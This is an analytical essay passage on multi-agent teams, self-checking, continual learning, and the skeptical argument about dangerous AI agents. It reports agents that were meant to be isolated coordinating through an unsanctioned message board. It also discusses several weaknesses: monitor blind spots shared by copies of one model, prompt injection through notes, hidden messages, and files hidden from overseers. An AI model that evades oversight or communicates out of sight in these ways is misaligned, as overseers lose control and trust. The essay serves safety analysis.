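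Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, and 61.6% when it could filter its tool outputs this way. When it could start subagents, it beat its best single-agent runs by 2.8%, though Anthropic does not specify whether this means percentage points.

The gain from filtering is about six times the gain from delegating, but the two can't be compared directly because they start from different baselines. Opus 4.6 reached 84% on the same benchmark with compaction, so the filtering test must have started from a much weaker setup than the model's best single-agent runs. The figures suggest that subagents add little once a single agent manages its context well, and the 3.5-point difference for K2.5 fits this too.

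### When a team helps

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and software joined their answers. A centralized team had an orchestrator, the agents in a decentralized team debated, and a hybrid team combined the two. All of them had the same tools and about the same budget of reasoning tokens. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

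| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software bug repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In finance, the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 80.8% in relative terms. These finance questions divide naturally into parts that subagents can work on at the same time. One can research the news about a merger, another the company's official filings and a third its operations.

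The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to happen in order. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move six blocks into place and craft the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

Teams also use much of a fixed token budget to communicate. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a centralized team took 27.7. A budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task therefore allows about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. This budget is very small by current standards, and a team with more tokens might lose less. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

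Averaged over all tasks and designs, the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is one agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. But the confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the effect could reach zero anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

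The rule matched 94% of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark, but its exceptions are large enough to matter. A debating team did slightly better than one agent on office tasks, even though the single agent scored 62.9%. On a test of command-line work, one agent scored only 34.4%, yet a centralized team did 19.2% worse. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately seems a better guide than a single threshold.

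Adding agents also eventually raises the number of tokens used per agent. In the software projects studied in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), this number was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. The total kept growing as agents were added, so a team of eight does not necessarily use the fewest tokens overall.

### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents often uses more computation than the single agent that developers compare it with. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving both the same number of reasoning tokens. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as a film's director and then that director's birthplace. The single agent received the whole budget. In the main team design, a planner divided the question into steps, and a series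 of agents shared the budget and passed their findings along.

With 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two question sets. The sequential team averaged 37.6%, a debating team 38.0%, and a team that split the question into parallel subtasks 34.2%. Tran and Kiela report that a single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning.

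Some individual results favoured teams. On one question set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% as a sequential team with the same nominal budget. But the budgets were less equal in practice, because a single Gemini call tended to stop well short of its budget, while a team's several calls produced more visible reasoning in total.

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. Suppose the single agent has the full context *C*, while the last agent in the team receives only a message *M* that other agents wrote from *C*. The single agent could write the same message and apply any rule the last agent might use to get an answer from it, so the lowest possible error rate with *C* cannot be higher than with *M*. This is an application of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about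 the answer.

The argument assumes that everything fits into one context and that the single agent uses that context perfectly. Real models can overlook facts in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams of agents to catch up with the single agent as this problem gets worse. Twenty subagents reading about 20 factories may also read far more than one context window can hold, so the result for short questions does not rule out a gain from using several agents on such a task.

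Another fair comparison is to run one agent several times and take the most common answer. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) checked nine earlier studies for this comparison. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single agent's one attempt, 53 no longer favoured the team when the single agent also had several attempts. Across the studies, teams scored on average 4.2 points below baselines that had several attempts or a budget matching the team's.

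A team's advantage can disappear when it is compared with a simple vote, as one set of results in a 2025 paper by Choi and colleagues shows. Single attempts averaged 67.0%, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%. A vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, would have scored 74.7%.

The vote was also much cheaper. Suppose a debate has *K* agents and *T* rounds, and each agent reads the others' last answers before every new round. It then uses as many tokens as

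*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = ½, the debate costs as much as 20 attempts. The vote used only five.

Debate can lower accuracy because agents also persuade each other of wrong answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If 80% start out right, 6% of all agents switch to the right answer and 8% switch to a wrong one, so accuracy falls. At these rates, debate raises accuracy only in groups where fewer than 75% start out right.

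Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all the agents have the same evidence, their messages cannot add information about the answer, although the extra computation may still help a model that reasons imperfectly. Communication can add information when each agent holds different evidence. In an extreme case, three agents each know one bit and must work out whether the number of ones is odd. Any two of them together have no information about the answer, but all three can work it out. Holding enough evidence between them does not guarantee that agents will find the answer, though. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a problem among copies of an open model, their debates did worse than random guessing among the four options.

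### Can a copy of the model check its work?

Two runs with the same weights may give different answers by chance, but both are likely to have higher error rates on the same questions. Suppose a model is always right on half of all questions and wrong 40% of the time on the other half, for an average error rate of 20%. Two runs would both be wrong on 8% of all questions (half of 40% × 40%), compared with 4% (20% × 20%) if their mistakes were unrelated.

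Voting is also less effective when the chance of error varies between questions. A majority of five runs would be wrong about 6% of the time if every question had a 20% chance of error, but about 16% of the time with the uneven questions. On questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, voting makes that error more likely.

Choi and colleagues' results give a rough indication of how much this matters. If five attempts each had an independent 67.0% chance of being right on every question, the majority would be right about 79.5% of the time. The actual vote scored 74.7%. Some of the shortfall may come from averaging, because the 67.0% combines different models and tests. The multiplication errors described earlier, which were far from random, are more direct evidence.

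Combining different models, an obvious way to make errors less alike, has not clearly helped so far. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Orchestrated mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Debating teams gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Most of the mixed teams combined models of unequal ability, so the results do not show how two equally strong models that make different mistakes would perform together.

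As with Anthropic's evaluator, a checker with the same weights can still help if it has new information. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members or orchestrator reviewed each other's findings made 22.7% fewer factual errors than one agent. The reduction was greatest, at 31.4%, in finance, where reviewers could compare figures. Teams that only joined their answers made 4.6% more errors than one agent. For the lamp recommendation, a subagent that emailed the factory to confirm its delivery date would probably help more than five that reread the same report.

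In Claude Code's auto mode, a second copy of Claude judges whether each command is safe before the command runs. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks whose general direction the user trusts. The second copy sees the command from a fresh context, but if training left both copies with the same blind spot, the second could approve a harmful command for the same reason the first wrote it.

One run of a model can imitate a team by writing as a planner, then a researcher, then a critic, and training could make it better at this. But the critic's words depend on everything the researcher wrote, including its mistakes. A critic that has not seen the researcher's reasoning needs a separate context, which means another run. Reasoning in parallel also requires more runs, because a single run can request five web pages at once but has to write out its reasoning about them one token at a time.

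Some of these needs may last longer than others. Larger context windows, and models that use them better, would weaken the case for giving each factory its own subagent. But they would not let a single run reason about five factories at once, or review its own answer without being influenced by its earlier reasoning.

Separate runs also need a way to exchange messages. In an orchestrated team, that channel is part of the scaffold, but developers do not always provide or control the channel that agents use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and cooperated through an unsanctioned message board, without a designed orchestrator.

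## What can skeptics of dangerous AI agents rest on these functions?

Memory, learning, exact computation and coordination all still depend partly on software outside the model. From this one could argue that today's methods will not lead to dangerous AI. The argument runs as follows, where F is any one of the four functions:

1. A dangerous general agent needs F.
2. Trained models lack F.
3. Current methods will not supply F.
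4. So current methods will not produce a dangerous general agent.

A general agent can do many kinds of long tasks with little supervision. A dangerous one could use that ability to cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers and shutting them down. If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. But "lack" can mean that a function is missing from the weights, or that it is missing from the whole agent, including its scaffold, files and tools.

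The argument works only if every premise is about the same thing, either the whole agent or the weights alone. The first premise is most plausible for the whole agent, since an intruder who needs a month has to keep track of which passwords have worked. The second is easiest to defend for the weights alone. Mixing the two proves nothing, because an agent can lack a function in its weights and have it in a file. To argue about the weights alone, a skeptic would have to show that a dangerous agent needs F inside them. For most of these functions that is hard to believe, just as a fraudster who keeps his victims' names in a notebook is no less dangerous than one who has memorized them.

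### The argument applied to each function

An agent can have persistent memory even if its model's weights are fixed, so skeptics can correctly claim only that the weights lack it. Fixed weights provably cannot contain a password that someone chose after training, but the agent can store the password in a text file. Some attacks would not need the file. A context window of 1 million tokens holds about three days of work at the 300,000 tokens a day assumed for the importing firm's assistant, so a two-day attack could fit into a single session.

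The need for outside help with exact computation is an even weaker reason for skepticism. Models still make mistakes with long numbers when they calculate unaided, but an agent that can break into a computer can already run programs that do the calculations for it.

For coordination, both premises are doubtful. Scaffolds can start as many runs as the budget allows, and Moonshot trained K2.5 to decide when to use them. A single agent often does as well as a team given the same number of tokens, so many harmful jobs may not need a team.

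Continual learning is the skeptic's best case. Almost all released models have fixed weights, but the evidence on whether the whole agent can learn is mixed. *Learning on the Job* found that notes can raise an agent's later success. Nobody has shown that notes can teach an agent a field full of unfamiliar ideas that build on one another, and Byrnes thinks they cannot. If F means this deeper kind of learning, a skeptic can defend the second premise for the whole agent. The first premise then becomes harder to defend, because breaking into a badly protected network may require only techniques that the model learned in training.

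### Critics of current methods

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in detail that AI systems lack something important. They write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*". Human experts collect the data, choose the training methods and decide when to move from one training stage to the next. A toddler with a new toy does all this alone. She may try it at random, watch another child or follow spoken instructions, and she switches between these without anyone designing a new training run.

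According to Dupoux and his co-authors, current AI lacks three abilities that are common among animals: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well one is doing. They think this helps explain why AI systems struggle in real use. Cases that were not in the training data keep appearing, and the mix of cases changes over time, so more past data cannot fully prepare a model.

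Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M selects what each of them should learn from and when. The parts are hard to build because they depend on one another. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's picture of the world, and System M needs reliable error signals from both. The researchers would therefore imitate evolution. A computer would simulate an agent's whole life, score the result, adjust the agent's starting design and repeat. Each simulated life gives this search only one data point. They expect the search to need millions of lives, each containing millions of data points, for a total of at least a trillion. They conclude that "fully autonomous, broad scope learning systems" are probably decades away.

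This strongly supports the second premise, and not only for the weights, because the paper also calls methods that adapt models during use minor variations on a rigid system. Its support for the third premise is weaker, since the trillion data points are what one evolutionary route requires and other routes may need fewer. The forecast is also for a system that learns as broadly and independently as a child, and an agent could shut down a hospital with far less ability than that.

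Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge dangers in their own proposal, including that the more freely a system explores and learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. Anyone who cites them for the skeptical conclusion needs other support for the first premise.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, bases his case on how well people learn. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he considered why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain part of this, because our ancestors needed to see and move for millions of years. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. Sutskever infers that people have a better learning method than current AI, not just a better starting point. He expects current AI methods to "go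 some distance and then peter out".

The inference is reasonable, but Sutskever says he cannot discuss his ideas about the missing method, so nobody outside his company can check them. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company is pursuing a different technical approach.

Sutskever accepts the third premise and still expects very powerful AI. He regards people as proof that a machine could learn this way, though he says it will be harder if neurons do more computation than we think. He expects such a system 5 to 20 years after the interview, between 2030 and 2045. It might resemble an eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job after deployment. Asked how to make this go well, he said that "the whole problem is the power". He thinks the failure of current methods would only delay powerful AI until someone finds better ones.

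Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is another critic of language models who expects a solution. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that these models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for 25 years that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, in which people write explicit rules. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he declared that Claude Code had proved him right. He found that its leaked source code had a central component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, some nested 12 levels deep. He describes much of this component as a big set of if-then rules that the founders of AI would have recognized. He also counts code execution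 as symbolic AI, because an ordinary program does an important part of the work.

This is a fair description of these agents. Claude Code combines a neural network with a large amount of ordinary software. Marcus also claims that Claude Code is better because of this combination and not because of scaling, which experiments can test. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 did as well on the hard tasks in the bare mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code, so the elaborate rules seem to add almost nothing for that model on those tasks. Both scaffolds gave the model a shell, though, so the result is compatible with Marcus's broader point that agents need ordinary programs.

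Neither claim is about danger. If hybrid systems work better than pure neural networks, developers are already building the better kind, which counts against the third premise. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus discusses approvingly a study in which a purpose-built hybrid model used far less energy than its rivals, but he calls the approach "not a panacea" and "just a starting point". His remaining complaint is that current AI is too unpredictable to trust, and an unpredictable agent may be more dangerous than a predictable one.

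### Did anyone solve continual learning in 2026?

Researchers at Anthropic expected the gap in learning to close much sooner. Transformer reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had "some evidence" for his view of continual learning. Douglas went further and predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Like Sutskever, both have a commercial interest, though theirs is in the success of current methods.

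Whether the prediction has come true depends on what counts as satisfying. A strict test would require a released model whose weights improve through its own work without losing older abilities. As of early October 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released one, and even the weights of Cursor's Composer stay fixed between releases. Published research is not close either, since even the best method in O'Neill and colleagues' twenty-fact experiment failed on more than half of the questions. A laboratory could have better unpublished results.

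A looser test requires only that an agent get better at its work over time, by any means. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that learning through notes will become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", as models get better at writing notes and at judging which ones matter. In its author's experience, Claude ignores an irrelevant note about an apple at the start of its context, while Kimi K2.5 always mentions it. *Learning on the Job* is evidence that this kind of improvement has begun, but few people would call the problem solved.

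Douglas's prediction therefore looks unfulfilled on the strict test and debatable on the loose one, with nearly three months of the year left. Even a clear failure would be weak evidence that current methods can never succeed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that current methods will never solve the problem and that they have a 25% chance of solving it each year. After a year without a solution, that person's probability for "never" should rise from 50% to only about 57% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75)).

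Others deny that the outcome matters much. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that language models could have a "transformational impact" even if they stayed near their current level and never learned continually. This contradicts the first premise, at least if the impact includes harm.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

Some of the disagreement is about whether outside aids should count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10%. By this measure GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The sample questions for that ability are simple, such as what is on the user's grocery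 list or the name of someone she met yesterday.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe long contexts and document retrieval as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness. They argue that long contexts use a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and do not scale to work that takes days or weeks. They do not consider retrieving facts from a database a substitute for an integrated memory that changes with experience. They worry that people who mistake such workarounds for general ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

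MemoryArena provides good evidence for the practical part of this criticism, since its agents often failed to use information that was in their notes. But the score of zero also depends on whether the test is of the model or of the whole agent. A test of the model alone would give no credit to an assistant that writes the grocery list in a file and opens it the next day, although its answer is right. Because each ability counts for 10% of the score, a system that gets no credit for stored notes can't score above 90%, however well it uses them.

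Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a proper long-term memory might instead be a module, such as a LoRA addition, that keeps adjusting the model's weights. This also makes memory hard to distinguish from an aid, because each user's addition would be a separate file, as notes are. The main differences from notes are that the model would not have to read the information as text, and that nobody could easily read it.

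The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a more generous view in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down new information. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They say that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside.

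"The Extended Mind" does not count every book a person could consult as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, can easily look things up in it, trusts what he reads there without checking, and wrote the entries because he accepted them at the time.

An AI agent's notes meet some of these conditions. A scaffold can make the notes folder available in every session, which is as dependable as carrying a notebook. Trust is more of a problem, because the folder may contain text copied from a malicious email, and an agent that believed everything in it would be easier to deceive. *AI-native Memory* (2024) takes a similar view of the whole system without relying on the philosophy. It compares the model's context to short-term memory and argues that AGI should be a system that also has long-term memory, as a computer has disk storage.

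Critics of Clark and Chalmers, notably Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reply that a tool does not become part of a mind just by being connected to one. The connection may also work less well than real memory. When Inga hears that 53rd Street is closed, she may realize at once that she will have trouble reaching the museum, but Otto will not unless he opens his notebook. An agent has the same problem when a new customs rule conflicts with a note it has not opened.

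The skeptical argument depends on how well the model and its notes work together, whatever we call the combination. A hospital would suffer just as much if the intruder's memory were only a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat AGI as a requirement for danger. They separately define AI that could create a pandemic, AI that could attack critical infrastructure, and AI that could sustain and defend itself indefinitely, and they write that each can arrive before or after AGI.

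### Can a model build its own scaffold?

One reply to the third premise is that a model good at programming could write the missing software itself. The functions would still be outside the weights, but people would no longer have to supply them.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, tested a version of this idea. Their agent, which mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to improve its own scaffold while the model weights stayed fixed. In each round, software ran the current version on a set of tasks and saved the results in an archive. The best version so far then read the archive, proposed an improvement and edited the code to make the next version.

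To choose the best version, the software combined accuracy with cost and speed:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Cost and time counted only up to $10 and 300 seconds. At 300 seconds the software stopped the attempt and halved its utility *U*. The agent soon replaced its basic tool, which could only overwrite whole files, with tools that changed selected lines. In the ninth round it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. Some of the results were:

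| Round | SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | LiveCodeBench (50 tasks) | Average cost per problem, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | $1.91 |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | $2.70 |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | $2.03 |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | $1.66 |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | $2.20 |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | $1.70 |

The main result, a rise from 17% to 53% on SWE-bench Verified, comes from a random 50 of the 500 tasks, and 53% was the best of 16 measurements. Scores on the same tasks also helped determine which version to build on, so the result does not show how well the final agent would do on new tasks. A score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, but a 36-point rise is too large to be only luck.

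A bigger reservation is that the agent started from a low score. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably held down the first scores, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved 49% of all 500 tasks in late 2024 with only a shell and a simple file editor. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a paper on another self-improving agent, the scaffold OpenHands reached 53.0% with the same model. The agent had therefore improved a slow scaffold until it performed about as well as scaffolds written by people. This is useful evidence that a model can improve scaffolds, but not that it can build better ones than people do.

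People also gave the first version its tools, subagents and an overseer, another model run that checked every 30 seconds for signs that the agent was stuck or off task. Robeyns and colleagues wrote the improvement loop, chose most of the tests and paid about $7,000 for the 15 rounds. The agent had trouble producing good new ideas, and a poor early idea often led to more like it.

Changing the scaffold helped much less with pure reasoning, and the agent made little progress in a second experiment on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. Its first version averaged 76% across the two tests, although o3-mini, the OpenAI model it used for reasoning, scored 87% and 79% on its own. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted a process that o3-mini had learned in training. They see this as a sign of limits to what a system can gain by rewriting only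 its scaffold.

A later paper, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), aims at self-improvement without evaluation. This would matter outside the laboratory, where an agent usually has no test scores for choosing its best version. But the finished agents were again tested on few tasks. One test uses 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, drawn from 11 projects. The other uses the 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the Darwin Godel Machine also ran on, 25 each from Django and Sphinx. With so few tasks, two runs with the same true success rate of 50% would often differ by 10 points. An agent could also improve on the second test by learning the conventions of those two projects.

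Self-built scaffolds are thus a good reply to the claim that agents must wait for people to write every function. A model that can edit a coding tool can also write a program that saves notes or starts another run, which is often simpler. Scaffolds are a weaker reply when the missing function is learning a new field in depth, because a scaffold that leaves the weights alone has the same limits as notes. An agent could write software to train its own weights, but it would need access to those weights and suitable chips, and would face the same problem of models forgetting earlier training that human researchers face.

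### Who controls a function outside the model?

Where a function is located affects how people can control an agent more than it affects whether a dangerous agent is possible. If the importing firm's assistant keeps its memory in a folder, someone can read the notes, delete a line or stop the folder from loading. The firm can also deny shell access to an assistant that only drafts letters, or limit how many subagents an assistant can start.

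A firm can also control what enters the memory. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting only approved processes write to long-term storage and quarantining text from users until it has been checked. It also recommends giving each entry a trust level that affects its search ranking. Instructions hidden in an email would then not automatically reach every later session.

These controls have gaps. An agent's notes can be hard to read, as was the shorthand that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself in ARC-AGI-3, and people cannot interpret the numbers in a Cartridge. An agent with a shell and network access may be able to save files where nobody looks, much as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used an unapproved message board. Whoever runs the scaffold also controls it. When a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with K2.5, anyone with suitable computers can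 give the model whatever memory and tools they like.

Learning in the weights would weaken control in another way. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, points out that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging base model. A safety test applies to the weights the tester had. If a company replaces those weights every five hours, as Cursor says it can, a week-long test ends about 33 versions later.

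Notes can also make a test outdated, since an assistant with six months of notes may behave differently from the one the developer tested. But a tester can run the same weights with and without the notes, and can remove half the notes at a time to find which ones caused a change. If the lessons are in the weights, the developer can restore an older version but cannot easily remove one lesson and keep the rest.

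Transformer notes that if a model updated itself whenever a user gave feedback, malicious users could easily teach it racism. Dupoux and colleagues describe a subtler problem for machines that choose what to learn. Animals evolved to reproduce, but they act on internal signals such as curiosity and pleasure, which can lead to addiction when the environment changes. A machine that learned from similar signals might pursue them in ways its designers did not intend. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people may need to audit and restrict System M, the part that controls learning.

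Robeyns and colleagues make a similar distinction between scaffolds and weights. Their agent displayed its reasoning, actions and subagents on a web page for people to inspect. They think fixed weights make it difficult, though not impossible, for a model to hide messages in its written reasoning. They expect higher risks from a system that also changes its weights, and they consider it clear that watching such a system would not be enough.

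A skeptic who is reassured that models lack these functions should therefore want them to stay outside the weights and under someone's control. But developers have commercial reasons to build them into the weights, because an assistant that learned like an employee would be worth much more.

### What is left of the skeptical case

These functions give little support to the claim that dangerous AI agents are impossible. It is logically impossible for a model's weights alone to contain facts from after training or to act, but an ordinary scaffold removes both limits. The other reasons for keeping functions outside the model don't prevent an agent from using those functions.

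Claims about timing are easier to defend. If the most dangerous agents would have to learn new fields on the job, and if neither notes nor current weight updates make that possible, then such agents cannot exist until someone invents a better method. Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years and the decades that Dupoux and colleagues expect are informed guesses about when that will happen. The first serious harm could come sooner, since some harms may require no such learning.

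Skeptics have better evidence for claims about reliability. Agents overlook facts in their notes, make mistakes in long calculations without a processor, and can repeat one another's errors when they work in teams. These are good reasons for an employer not to leave an agent alone with an important job. The same failures offer less protection against an attacker, who may need to succeed only once. If an agent completes a break-in 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because defenders may notice early failures and respond, and some attacks allow only one try.

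Skeptics have their strongest case with jobs that require learning a large private system. Nobody has shown that an agent can become fluent in such a system when its many parts depend on one another and resemble nothing in the agent's training, as with a firm's own method of rating risk. The same gap would hinder an agent that tried to sabotage a factory with custom-built controls and no public manual, but it would matter much less at a hospital that runs common software with known weaknesses.
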